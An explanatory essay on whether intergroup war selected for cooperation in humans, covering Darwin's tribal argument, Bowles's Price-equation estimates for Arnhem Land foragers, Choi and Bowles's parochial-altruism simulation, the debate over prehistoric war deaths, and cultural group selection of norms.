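# War as a selective force for cooperation, from human state formation to military AI competition

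## What does it mean to say that war selects for cooperation?

Many theorists in biology, anthropology and history hold that war between groups made people more cooperative within them. On this view, groups whose members fought for one another, contributed their share and trusted each other tended to defeat groups whose members did not, and the winners' habits, rules and perhaps genes became more common. The best-known early statement is in Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin imagined two early tribes competing in the same country. If one had more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members", always ready to warn and defend each other, it would conquer the other. A tribe with even more of these social qualities would later defeat the victor, and the qualities would slowly spread. Darwin wrote that a tribe rich in patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy "would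 be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection."

Darwin added the condition that other circumstances be equal, and he knew that they seldom are. He also credited victory to numbers, weapons, bodily strength and above all technical skill, and he admitted that it is very difficult to judge why one tribe succeeded and another did not. He supported the value of loyalty with a general claim about soldiers, that disciplined troops beat a disorderly crowd chiefly because each man has confidence in his comrades. This is a plausible conjecture about a tendency, but Darwin did not show that the more faithful side won any particular war because it was more faithful.

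### The free-rider problem

Loyalty in war is hard to explain because someone who hides at home while enough others defend the village shares in the safety they provide and runs less risk. Philosophers and economists call this the free-rider problem, where a free rider is someone who enjoys a shared benefit but leaves the burden of providing it to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that produce it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on what the rest do.

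Volunteering to defend a country against attack fits all three. A potential recruit can reason that if the others fight, the country will be safe without him, and if they don't, he can't save it, so he is better off staying home either way. If enough people reason like this, the country goes undefended and they all end up worse off than if they had all served.

Cooperation is harder to explain in large societies, where most people now live, than in small bands. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Similarly, a raiding party of six will notice a missing man and may fail without him, whereas an army of ten thousand will neither notice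 nor fail.

Darwin described the difficulty in terms of children. Within a group, war can leave fewer descendants to the people who help the group win. A man who would sacrifice his life rather than betray his comrades often leaves no offspring to inherit his character, and the men who go first to the front die in larger numbers than the rest. Darwin therefore thought it hardly probable that natural selection could increase such virtues within a single tribe. He also noted that standing armies take the fittest young men, expose them to early death and keep them from marrying, while weaker men stay at home and raise families.

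Darwin had two further answers, neither of which depends on conquest. As people gained foresight, each would learn that those who help others usually receive help in return. He thought the love of praise and the dread of blame were more powerful still. A man with no deep instinct for self-sacrifice might risk his life for glory, and because his example would stir the same wish in others, he might do his tribe more good than by having children. (Darwin also supposed that long-practised habits tend to become hereditary, an idea geneticists later rejected.) The more that returned favours and reputation benefit cooperators, the less war is needed to explain cooperation. Biologists still disagree about whether the dispositions that solve free-rider problems required selection among groups or selection among individuals was enough.

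### Two villages

The tribal argument is easier to judge with a numerical example of two villages, each with 100 people. The first has 80 cooperators, who stand watch and fight, and the second has 20. Everyone else stays at home. Cooperators die younger and raise fewer children than their neighbours, so over a generation their share of each village falls by 5 percentage points, leaving 75 in the first and 15 in the second. Across both villages, their share falls from 50% to 45%, as expected from the free-rider problem.

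Then the villages go to war. The first fields 75 fighters against the second's 15 and wins. It kills or drives out the losers and settles its surplus population on their land, with the same proportion of cooperators as at home. There are again two villages of 100, each with 75 cooperators. The share of cooperators had fallen within both villages, but their share of the total population rose from half to three quarters.

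The result depends on several unstated assumptions. One is that the more cooperative village wins the war. If the less cooperative village won, the overall share would be 15%. Over many pairs of villages, the average share rises above its initial 50% only if the more cooperative side wins at least 59 wars in every 100, so courage that only slightly improved the odds of winning would become less common on average.

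The story also depends on the victors replacing the defeated. Darwin remarked that a victorious tribe often grows by absorbing other tribes. If the first village had instead absorbed all 100 of the losers, the merged population would have had 90 cooperators out of 200, or 45%, the same share as in the two villages combined before the war. Absorption raises the share of cooperators only if the newcomers adopt the winners' ways, and people can adopt new customs but not new genes.

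Finally, war can keep selecting for cooperation only if something keeps making groups different from one another. After the victory the two villages are identical, so another war between them would change nothing, while free riding continues to reduce the share of cooperators in each.

The same arithmetic can favour altruism without war. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, sets out a peaceful version devised by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. In evolutionary models, altruism is behaviour that benefits other members of one's group but on balance reduces one's own expected number of offspring. Suppose one group of 100 has 80 altruists and another group of 100 has 20. Everyone starts with an expected 10 offspring, and each altruist gives up 1 and adds 5, spread over the other 99 members of the group. In the first group, altruists average 12.99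 offspring and non-altruists 14.04. In the second, the figures are 9.96 and 11.01. Altruists do worse than non-altruists in both groups, so their share falls from 80% to 78.7% in the first and from 20% to 18.4% in the second. But the first group grows to 1,320 and the second only to 1,080, so when the two mix, altruists make up 51.6% of the total, up from 50% at the start.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of a population can reverse in the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* attributes the altruists' case to where they live. More of them live where survival is higher, and survival is higher there because more of them live there. War strengthens this effect. A peaceful difference in growth moved the total by less than two points in a generation, while a war of replacement moved it by thirty.

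Gildenhuys accepts the calculations but argues that the peaceful model involves no selection between the two groups. The groups dissolve into a common pool from which new groups form, so a successful group never produces another like itself. Only organisms reproduce, and altruists gain because most of their help goes to other altruists. He still allows a case for selection between whole populations, each of which divides into such groups and mixes again. The objection is weaker for the warring villages, because the winning village founds a second village like itself.

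### What selection needs, and what it may act on

Selection here means that some variants become more common because their bearers survive, reproduce or are copied more than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions that together cause a population to change: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents succeed or fail.

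Lewontin pointed out that these conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so culture can serve as well as genes. They also do not specify what the individuals are. If whole populations take the place of organisms, the same conditions describe how one population comes to make up more of a species at the expense of others. This is group selection, which works through the success or failure of whole groups and not only of the individuals within them. For war to select for cooperation in this way, groups must differ in how well their members cooperate, the differences must last from one generation to the next, and the more cooperative groups must win more often. Lewontin also warned that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection above the level of the individual, but almost no direct evidence that it happens.

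Theorists of war have applied the scheme to three different things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

The first is genes. In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2006) asked whether lethal competition among early human groups could have spread an inherited predisposition to altruism. In his account, the outcome depends on whether selection among groups, which promotes altruism, is stronger than selection within them, which tends to eliminate it. Most biologists had expected selection within groups to be stronger, because people move and marry between groups. This keeps the groups genetically similar, so replacing one with another changes little. Judging whether humans were an exception requires formal models and measurements of how much early groups differed.

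Norms are in some respects a better candidate for group selection. A norm is a shared rule about how to behave, such as a duty to join a raid or to shun a coward. Newcomers can learn a group's norms from the people around them, so movement between groups need not erase the differences between them. Norms can also spread without anyone dying, when a defeated people adopts the victors' customs or an impressed neighbour copies them. Theorists use the term cultural group selection for group selection on learned norms and institutions, which spread by conquest, migration or imitation.

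The third is state institutions, such as taxation, conscription, courts and a civil service. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues that war spread the burdensome norms and institutions that hold very large societies together, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that preparing for and fighting wars built the states of modern Europe. This kind of cooperation may involve no goodwill. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes proposed to solve the free-rider problem with a ruler strong enough to make people worse off if they disobeyed. A conscript who marches because deserters are hanged is cooperating in the broad sense of acting together for a shared benefit, whether from goodwill, norms, payment or force, but that doesn't make him an altruist. Evidence that war built strong states is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it made people kinder, even to their own side.

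### Selection, design and exposure

War can raise cooperation without selection. One way is design, in which someone creates an institution because they foresee a use for it. A ruler who fears invasion may set up a tax office and a standing army, and might have done so even if no state had ever fallen. Another is exposure, in which living through a war changes people. Villagers who face danger together might learn to rely on each other and continue to do so afterwards. This could raise the number of cooperators in the losing village as much as in the winning one.

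Selection can be distinguished from design and exposure by asking what would have happened if no group had done better than any other. Governments would still have designed institutions, and people under bombardment would still have changed, but selection would have stopped. The three also need different evidence. Evidence for selection must show that groups which were already more cooperative went on to win and spread, evidence for design that governments reformed themselves with war in mind, and evidence for exposure that people who went through a war differ from otherwise similar people who did not.

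In practice these processes overlap. Darwin described a clever man who invents a new weapon. The rest of his tribe copy it out of self-interest, and the better-armed tribe spreads and supplants its rivals, so selection among tribes makes the invention common. A king who copies the army of a neighbour who has just beaten him is harder to classify. He is designing his army, but he chose the model because it won, and theorists of cultural group selection count such imitation as part of that process. Exposure to war can also contribute to selection, if the habits people learn in one war last long enough to help them win the next.

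### Cooperation and morality

War can select for cooperation within a group without making its members more moral, because morality also concerns how they treat everyone else. Fidelity, obedience and courage are as useful to an army carrying out a massacre as to one preventing it. Darwin therefore moved too quickly from the success of loyal tribes to the conclusion that the standard of morality would tend to rise everywhere.

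Darwin himself gave grounds for doubt in an earlier chapter of *The Descent of Man*, where he observed that early peoples practised the social virtues almost entirely within the tribe. He wrote that murder and treachery inside it brought lasting disgrace, while robbing strangers was generally considered honourable and killing them could earn a man praise. His evidence came from travellers' and colonial officials' reports about "savages", which deserve little trust as descriptions of those societies. They even include a counterexample, the African women who looked after the Scottish explorer Mungo Park. But the doubt does not depend on these reports, because the cooperators in the village example did not need to treat the other village well, and their share rose most when they wiped it out.

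Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These people would still have a conscience, but what they felt was right would depend on what had helped the hive.

He did expect sympathy to widen. As small tribes joined into larger communities, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that he should extend it to members of his nation he had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep it from reaching people of all nations. He attributed this widening to reason, habit, instruction and example. He thought success in the struggle for life had played little or no part in compassion for animals, the furthest extension of sympathy. War might still have helped sympathy widen indirectly,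 since conquest is one way small tribes are united into large ones.

There are therefore two questions to put to the evidence. The first is how much cooperation war produced within groups, and how much of that would have arisen without it. The second is whether the cooperation ever extended to outsiders, including enemies, neutral neighbours and conquered peoples.

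## How can war spread a trait that costs its bearers?

War spreads altruism easily in the two-village example because the villages differ enormously and fight to the finish. Real neighbouring groups are often much alike and may go a generation without a serious fight. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, asked how large a sacrifice war could have supported among hunter-gatherers, given how much they fought and how much their groups differed. His answer, c*, is the largest sacrifice at which an altruistic trait could still become more common. He measured sacrifice in offspring, so a value of 0.03 means that an altruist has about 3% fewer offspring than a neighbour without the trait.

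### Selection between groups and within them

Bowles starts from the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in the share of altruists into an effect of selection between groups and an effect of selection within them:

Δp = var(pj) × βG + E{var(pij)} × βi

- Δp is the change, over one generation, in the share of altruists in the whole population.
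- pj is the share of altruists in group j, and var(pj) is its variance, a measure of how much groups differ from one another.
- βG is the effect of a group's share of altruists on the average number of descendants its members leave.
- pij is 1 if person i in group j is an altruist and 0 if not, and E{var(pij)} is the average variance inside groups, a measure of how far altruists and non-altruists live side by side.
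- βi is the effect of being an altruist on a person's own number of descendants.

The first product is positive when groups with more altruists leave more descendants, and the second is negative when altruists leave fewer descendants than other members of their group.

In Bowles's model, war acts through βG. In each generation, a group has a probability k of fighting another group. If it fights, it wins with probability λ, which rises with its share of altruists. The losing group disappears, and the winner doubles in size and then splits into two groups of the usual size. If the usual size counts as 1, a group's expected size in the next generation is (1 − k) × 1 + kλ × 2 + k(1 − λ) × 0, or 1 − k + 2kλ. If λA is the rate at which λ rises with the share of altruists, then βG = 2kλA.

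An altruist loses c but gets a little back. In a group of n people, one more altruist raises the share of altruists by 1/n, which improves everyone's prospects in war, including the altruist's own. So βi = −c + 2kλA/n.

The last ingredient is FST, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups and not within them. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same mix, to 1, when each group is uniform and the groups differ. In the terms of the Price equation it is var(pj) divided by the sum of var(pj) and E{var(pij)}, so FST/(1 − FST) is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them. Altruism spreads when Δp is above zero, which requires

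FST/(1 − FST) > −βi/βG = c/(2kλA) − 1/n

and solving for c gives the largest cost that war could offset:

c* = 2kλA × [FST/(1 − FST) + 1/n]

c* rises with more frequent war, a steeper advantage for altruistic groups, or greater differences between groups, and it falls as groups get larger. The two villages, with 80 and 20 cooperators in every 100, had an FST of 0.36. Bowles found 18 usable estimates of FST among living hunter-gatherers, with a median of only 0.075. The figure he used for northern Australia, 0.04, corresponds to two villages with 60 and 40 cooperators in every 100.

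### Three peoples of Arnhem Land

To estimate the values in his formula, Bowles looked for foragers who lived near one another, had little contact with farmers or herders, and had left records of both their war deaths and their genes. He found them in Arnhem Land, on Australia's northern coast. The model needs k, the chance of a war to the finish, which he could calculate from d, the fraction of all recorded deaths due to war. In the model, people die in war only when their group loses, which happens with probability k(1 − λ). Since every war has one winner and one loser, λ averages one half, so d = k/2 and k = 2d.

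For the Murngin, war caused 20.7% of deaths, so k is 0.414, the equivalent of a war of annihilation every two or three generations. Bowles set λA at 2, took an FST of 0.040 from seven Aboriginal groups, and set n at 26, the size of one generation in an alliance of three typical bands. Then

c* = 2 × 0.414 × 2 × [0.040/0.960 + 1/26] = 1.656 × 0.0801 ≈ 0.133

By one calculation, war could spread a trait that reduces the number of offspring its bearers have by up to 13%. The same calculation gives lower figures for two neighbouring peoples.

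| People | Deaths from war (d) | c* with n = 26 | c* in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 0.207 | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Tiwi | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Anbara | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

Even the Anbara figure is large by evolutionary standards. Without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would cut the share of altruists from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations, or some 4,000 years. Bowles also translated the cost into battlefield risk. He assumed that everyone in a losing group dies, and that in a winning group each altruist has a one-in-five chance of dying while the others survive. The altruist's extra risk is then 0.2 times the share of deaths caused by war. That share averages 14% in Bowles's data, which makes the extra risk 0.028.

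In this second example, courage would spread whether wars were common or rare, because the warrior's cost (0.2d) is below c* (0.64d with the Arnhem Land figures) and both are proportional to d. If wars were rare, it would spread more slowly, and chance could more easily outweigh selection. The death rate matters much more for traits that also cost something in peacetime, such as sharing food with people who never return the favour. The argument over how much prehistoric people fought therefore matters mainly for whether war can explain everyday generosity, and less for whether it can explain bravery.

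Part of c* is offset by the altruist's own share in the group's improved chances, the 1/n term, so that part isn't altruism in the strict sense. The last column of the table leaves this term out, which removes almost half the total for the Murngin. An individual who gives up 0.133 and gets back 0.064 makes a net sacrifice of 0.069, the most that selection between groups can support here.

Bowles acknowledges that nobody can measure λA for hunter-gatherers. At his value of 2, if one group has 10 percentage points more altruists than its enemy, the enemy can expect 1.5 times as many deaths, which is equivalent to the first group winning six wars in ten. That assumption seems reasonable, but c* is proportional to λA, so halving λA would halve every figure in the table. If numbers, surprise or terrain decided most fights, λA could be far lower.

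The conversion from deaths to wars of annihilation also assumes that the winners' children fill the losers' places, which may often not have happened. *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare* (Glowacki and Wrangham, 2013) collects reports from small-scale societies where raiders seldom sought land and fighting left wide border zones that neither side dared to use. In northern Kenya, the threat of raids kept herders out of 47% of the Turkana district. If each side replaces its own dead and the ground between them stays empty, a high death rate does little to change the share of altruists. But Bowles notes that weaker chimpanzee groups cede territory to stronger ones, and defeated foragers may have done the same without anyone planning it.

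### When war and altruism evolve together

Bowles's formula takes the amount of war as given. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, had earlier built a computer simulation in which the willingness to fight evolves as well. Each simulated person carries two genes. One makes them altruistic or not, and the other makes them parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. This gives four types:

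- Parochial altruists help their own group and are the only ones who fight.
- Tolerant altruists help their own group but do not fight.
- Parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders but leave the fighting to others.
- Tolerant non-altruists get along with outsiders and make no sacrifices for anyone.

Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) sets out the procedure step by step. It starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant non-altruists. In every generation, each group meets another. The probability of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group times the share in the other, so two groups that are each 80% tolerant have a 64% chance of peace and a 36% chance of hostility.

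Hostility leads to war only if the sides are unequal, because evenly matched groups are assumed to avoid damaging fights. Suppose one group has 70% parochial altruists and the other 50%. The chance of war then equals the gap, 20%. If they fight, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. After a victory, each surviving member of the losing group has a 50% chance of dying, which is 2.5 times the gap. Children of randomly chosen couples from the winning group then replace the dead on both sides.

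When a meeting is peaceful, each tolerant person gains from every tolerant person in the other group, as they would from trade or help in a bad season, while parochial people gain nothing. Inside each group, each altruist then gives up 0.01 of their payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. People have children in proportion to their payoffs, a quarter of the new generation moves to other groups, and the cycle repeats for 50,000 generations.

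The population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruistic, about 15% are parochial, and only 4% are both. Most people are tolerant non-altruists, who prosper because their groups trade with other tolerant groups. In the warlike state, about 85% are altruistic and 85% parochial, two thirds of the population are parochial altruists, and three quarters of meetings are hostile. Actual wars are most frequent between these two states, when parochial altruists make up 40–70% of the population, because groups are then more likely to be unequal. Shifts between the two states are rare but can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

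In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation. This is less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated from archaeology and ethnography, so the result does not require an implausible amount of killing. However, groups must stay different from one another. Both parochial altruists and war deaths become less common when groups are larger or migration is higher.

In this model, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders succeeds alone. Altruists who never fight lose out to the free riders around them, and hostile people who won't fight give up the gains from trade and win nothing in return. Together, the two traits lead to wars, which groups with many parochial altruists (people with both traits) tend to win. Generosity at home combined with goodwill abroad, which most people would consider morally best, is not a stable outcome, and the peaceful state is peaceful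 because people gain from trade.

This result depends partly on the design. Choi and Bowles held group size fixed in the absence of conquest, so a generous group that raises more children cannot send out more emigrants or found new groups. They did this to isolate the role of war. It makes the setting harder for altruism, but it also means that we cannot learn from the simulation whether war was necessary. In the peaceful version of the two-group example, altruists gained ground through the kind of growth that Choi and Bowles exclude. Their rules of war also favor parochial altruists, since the side with more of them never loses, though it may draw.

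Choi and Bowles write that there is no evidence for the two genes in their model, or that single genes could govern behavior as complex as helping others and killing. They claim only that a warlike predisposition, if one exists, could have evolved together with altruism as their model describes. They add that teaching and experience readily redirect or override hostility to outsiders, and that any inference about people today would need a model of cultural learning.

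### How much did prehistoric people fight?

Bowles took his death rates from 23 estimates, 15 of them from archaeological sites and eight from descriptions of living or recent peoples. War caused an average of 14% of adult deaths in each set. The estimates range from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia, on the Nile.

He lists biases that could make estimates of war deaths from skeletons too high or too low. Highly mobile foragers often left their dead unburied, so burial sites over-represent more settled people. Archaeologists may be more eager to publish on skeletons with arrowheads in them. A skeleton also seldom reveals whether the killer came from another group or the same one. But some violent deaths go uncounted because most bones are missing and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. One Californian museum collection contains remains of 2,185 prehistoric people,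 but over 90% of their bones are missing. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

The dates of the archaeological estimates are also a problem. The model concerns the Late Pleistocene, which ended roughly 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand years after it. Six of the 15 estimates come entirely from the past 5,500 years, and five of those six come from California and British Columbia. The 14% average therefore summarizes the evidence that happened to survive and doesn't measure Pleistocene life.

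The anthropologist Douglas Fry and his colleague Patrik Söderberg challenged the picture more directly in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013). They took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard anthropological sample, to avoid choosing convenient cases, and examined every killing described in the main early sources on each one. They found 148 lethal events. Half were interpersonal, such as fights over a particular woman or revenge on a particular killer, and 50 (34%) were between groups. The Tiwi accounted for 38 of those 50. In the other 20 societies, only 15% of lethal events were between groups, and ten of the 21 societies had no killing by more than one attacker. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most killings among mobile foragers were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. They also objected that some of the deaths Bowles counted as war deaths came from massacres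 of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers.

Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that Fry and Söderberg had measured the share of killings that look like war, whereas his model needs the share of all deaths that are due to conflict between groups, whatever the motive. A society could have three murders for every death in a raid and still lose enough people in raids to matter in his model. The Tiwi, for example, are the violent exception in Fry and Söderberg's data, but their rate of war deaths is below the average in Bowles's, so dropping them would raise his average. Dropping the two estimates that include killings by outsiders would lower it only from 14% to 13%.

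He also argued that their sample understates ancient war. It leaves out archaeological evidence and settled foragers, who lived along rich coasts and rivers during the Pleistocene and often fought a great deal in later periods. The societies in the sample lived under states that were trying to suppress fighting. They also lived in a far more stable climate than that of the Pleistocene, when droughts and migrations would have brought strangers into contact.

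The reply is convincing on the main point. Counts of killings without population sizes or time periods can't be used to estimate d, so they can't refute a claim about it. But contact with states is a problem for both sides, because it stopped some wars and caused others.

In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) checked the books that Fry and Söderberg used and found a more serious fault. If a source described warfare but gave no number of dead, Fry and Söderberg recorded a count of zero for that society. Their data include one lethal event for the Yukaghir of Siberia, a case of cannibalism during a famine. But the source describes villages posting sentries against raids, attackers killing sleeping warriors, and victors sharing out captured girls. The source for the Kaska of north-western Canada describes raids and scalping in detail, but the data include no killings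 between groups for them either. Glowacki cites older surveys in which about 90% of forager societies had war at least occasionally. Many of the peaceful exceptions, such as the Mbuti of central Africa, lived beside more powerful farming peoples and depended on them for food.

Evidence from the Pleistocene is thin. Glowacki reports that only about a dozen African sites from the past 200,000 years have yielded particularly informative human remains, and most finds are teeth or fragments. The clearest case is Jebel Sahaba, a Nubian cemetery more than 13,000 years old that has the highest figure in Bowles's table. Of at least 61 people there, 41 had injuries, some healed and some not, which suggests repeated raids. At Nataruk in Kenya, about 10,000 years ago, ten of 12 intact skeletons had apparently lethal wounds, but *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence from a precolonial later stone age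 communal burial in South Africa* notes that other researchers attribute some of these injuries to damage after death.

Some archaeologists read the same record as evidence that war had a beginning. R. Brian Ferguson (2008), in *War Before History*, argues that signs of war appear after a period without war, though he places most of his colleagues between that view and the belief that war has always existed. Because so few intact skeletons survive, the lack of known early massacres is only weak evidence of early peace, and it is no evidence of a 14% death rate.

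More recent work has moved away from treating the past as either peaceful or violent. Hugo Meijer's *The Origins of War* (2024), a global survey of the archaeology, concludes that relations between groups ranged from cooperation to conflict and varied greatly by period and region. In the Nile Valley, according to Glowacki, skeletons from the crowded later period have fewer violent injuries than those from the sparsely settled Pleistocene. Beads travelled more than 3,000 kilometres across southern Africa from about 50,000 years ago. The Andaman Islanders, who raided each other at dawn, also had a ceremony in which enemies wept together and exchanged weapons. Glowacki thinks that natural selection favoured both the capacity for war and the capacity to cooperate across group boundaries. If he is right, neither of Choi and Bowles's two states describes the human past very well, because groups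 seem to have moved between war and trade within a lifetime, sometimes with the same neighbours.

### Does bravery need group selection?

All of this assumes that fighting for the group is a sacrifice. In *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, the evolutionary theorists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1988) proposed that people evolved to attack in coalitions because doing so gave the attackers themselves access to resources that would help them reproduce. On that view, men who go raiding take a risk that benefits them on average.

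Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman (2008), in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, built a mathematical model of two traits in men. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win. The victors may gain mates, as when their men replace the losers and father children with the women of the defeated group, or territory, which lets the women of the winning group raise more children. In the model, either gain is enough to drive the evolution of both traits. Selection is at least twice as strong on bravery as on belligerence, because bravery helps in defence as well as in attack.

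Their analysis uses Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. The rule holds that selection favours a costly act if the benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness to the actor, exceeds the cost. Relatedness here means how much more likely they are to share genes by descent with the actor than a random member of the population is. When people seldom move between groups, group members become related in this sense even if they aren't close family.

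Lehmann and Feldman then set relatedness to zero. Belligerence could still spread, but only if it benefited the belligerent man himself on balance, and the maximum harm it could do him and still spread fell sharply. They concluded that relatedness plays a crucial part, and they criticised Choi and Bowles for suggesting that kin selection was not important to their own results.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Choi and Bowles meant that their fighters don't seek out close relatives, which is true. But FST and relatedness both measure how much more alike two members of a group are than two people drawn from the whole population. If FST is zero, Bowles's formula reduces to c* = 2kλA/n, which is the fighter's own share of the spoils. Lehmann and Feldman reach the same conclusion when they set relatedness to zero. One can therefore describe the process as selection between groups or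 as selection for helping relatives. Under either description, genetic resemblance within groups is necessary for real self-sacrifice but not for self-interested fighting.

How much of the fighting was self-interested depends on the rewards, and warriors in the societies that supply the data received quite a few. Glowacki and Wrangham searched ethnographies of 20 small-scale societies for benefits to warriors. Among the Murngin, Bowles's strongest case, warriors could capture women and gain status and spiritual powers. Tiwi warriors married better or earlier and attracted allies. Across the sample, societies that offered warriors more kinds of reward had higher death rates from war. The correlation fits the idea that rewards get men to take greater risks, though dangerous wars might equally lead a society to reward its warriors more. In either case, fighting was less of a net loss to warriors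 than the risk of death alone suggests, and for some men it may not have been a net loss at all.

These rewards don't remove the free-rider problem entirely. Somebody has to praise the warriors and provide the brides, and each person would be better off leaving that to others. But honouring a brave man is a much smaller sacrifice than dying beside him, so selection between groups would not need to be nearly as strong to sustain the practice.

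Lehmann and Feldman's model exaggerates the selection pressure on bravery by assuming that fathers' genes, not the sons' own, determine how brave sons are. A father loses less of his genetic stake than the son does when the son dies, so he is more willing to risk the son's life. If the sons' own genes determined their bravery, the pressure might fall by as much as half.

Relatedness also falls as groups grow. Lehmann and Feldman found that genes for bravery could spread in groups with about 50 adults of each sex if only a tenth of people moved away each generation, while learned traits might spread in groups of any size. Lehmann told Phys.org, in *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), that he did not think the model helped explain war between states.

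## Do cooperative norms spread when one society defeats another?

Migration can erase genetic differences between groups while leaving cultural ones in place. Suppose the two villages with 80 and 20 cooperators in every 100 exchange a quarter of their people each generation. If cooperation is genetic, the villages will have 65 and 35 cooperators in every 100 after one generation, and FST will have fallen from 0.36 to 0.09. After two generations it will be about 0.02. But if cooperation is a custom and newcomers follow the local one, the villages will stay as different as they were, even with the same migration.

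In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) accept Darwin's argument about competing tribes, but doubt that groups larger than families could stay genetically different enough for that argument to apply to genes. They apply it to norms and institutions instead, a theory known as cultural group selection, and suggest that genetic changes followed the cultural ones. In a society that punishes rule-breakers, for example, people who find rules easy to learn and obey should leave more children. This genetic part of the theory remains a conjecture. When Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, the best-understood cases of culture changing human genes involved milk digestion and malaria resistance, not behaviour.

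### How different are neighbouring cultures?

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured cultural differences among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples of northern Kenya. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper conduct, on subjects from cattle raids to family life, and calculated FST from the answers.

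FST determines how large a group benefit must be to outweigh a cost to individuals. It follows from the Price equation that a costly trait spreads only if

gain to the group / cost to the individual > (1 − FST)/FST

The gain here is how much members' average success rises when everyone in the group has the trait instead of no one. The cost is how much worse members with the trait do than group members without it.

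| What differs, and between whom | FST | Gain needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, largest difference among 27 neighbouring peoples in Congo | 0.002 | 499 |
| Genes, Bowles's figure for northern Australia | 0.040 | 24 |
| Norms, most different clans or sections within one Kenyan people | 0.058 | 16 |
| Norms, most similar pair of Kenyan peoples | 0.087 | 10 |
| Norms, most different pair of Kenyan peoples | 0.215 | 4 |

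Cultural FST exceeds genetic FST most between whole peoples, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of members. Between some clans of the same people, cultural FST was only 0.002, as low as the genetic FST from Congo. If selection among groups shaped these norms, the norms should favour the Turkana or the Samburu as a whole over any single clan.

But people do not always follow the norms they agree with. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a critical review of the theory, Smith (2020) gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. Surveys of stated norms may therefore overstate how differently neighbouring peoples behave.

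Richerson and colleagues suggest several ways in which cultures could stay different despite migration. One is conformity, a tendency to copy what most people nearby are doing. A migrant who conforms doesn't bring foreign customs into the new village. Dialects and other markers of group membership also help people recognise whom to copy. But the evidence for conformity in cooperation is weak. Smith reports that when players in economic experiments can copy one another, they tend to copy those who earn the most, who are often the most selfish.

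People who believe that group membership is learned can still be hostile to outsiders. In *Intergroup Violence Without Essentialist Beliefs* (2026), Zefferman and Mathew asked Turkana warriors to imagine babies switched at birth between the Turkana and the Toposa, with whom they exchange deadly raids. They asked whether a child's nature would come from its birth parents or from the people who raised it. Only four of the 162 warriors gave answers consistent with a belief that ethnic nature is inborn. Believing that upbringing makes someone a Turkana would make it easy to accept an enemy's child into the group, but it evidently doesn't stop warriors from raiding the child's relatives.

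### How punishment keeps a norm in place

Punishment can preserve differences between groups even if people care only about their own interests. Suppose a man would give up two goats to avoid the risk and lost time of joining a raid, but his neighbours take five goats from anyone who stays home. He is three goats better off if he joins. In the next village nobody imposes fines, so a man there is two goats better off staying home. Both customs are stable because no man in either village gains by being the only one to change.

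Somebody still has to collect the fines, and each villager would prefer to leave that to others. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. In Boyd and Richerson's solution, people also punish those who refuse to punish. Once almost everyone obeys, people seldom have to carry out this threat, so maintaining it takes little effort.

Punishment could enforce a rule against stealing from neighbours or a rule that warriors must kill every captive. Boyd and Richerson write, in a passage Smith quotes, "It is irrelevant whether *X* benefits the group or is socially destructive." Reputation and the withdrawal of favours can also sustain either kind of rule. Punishment therefore can't explain why so many societies have useful norms, since it would sustain useless ones equally well. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that groups drift into different stable norms, and that groups whose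 norms make them stronger then displace other groups, attract their members or inspire them to imitate those norms.

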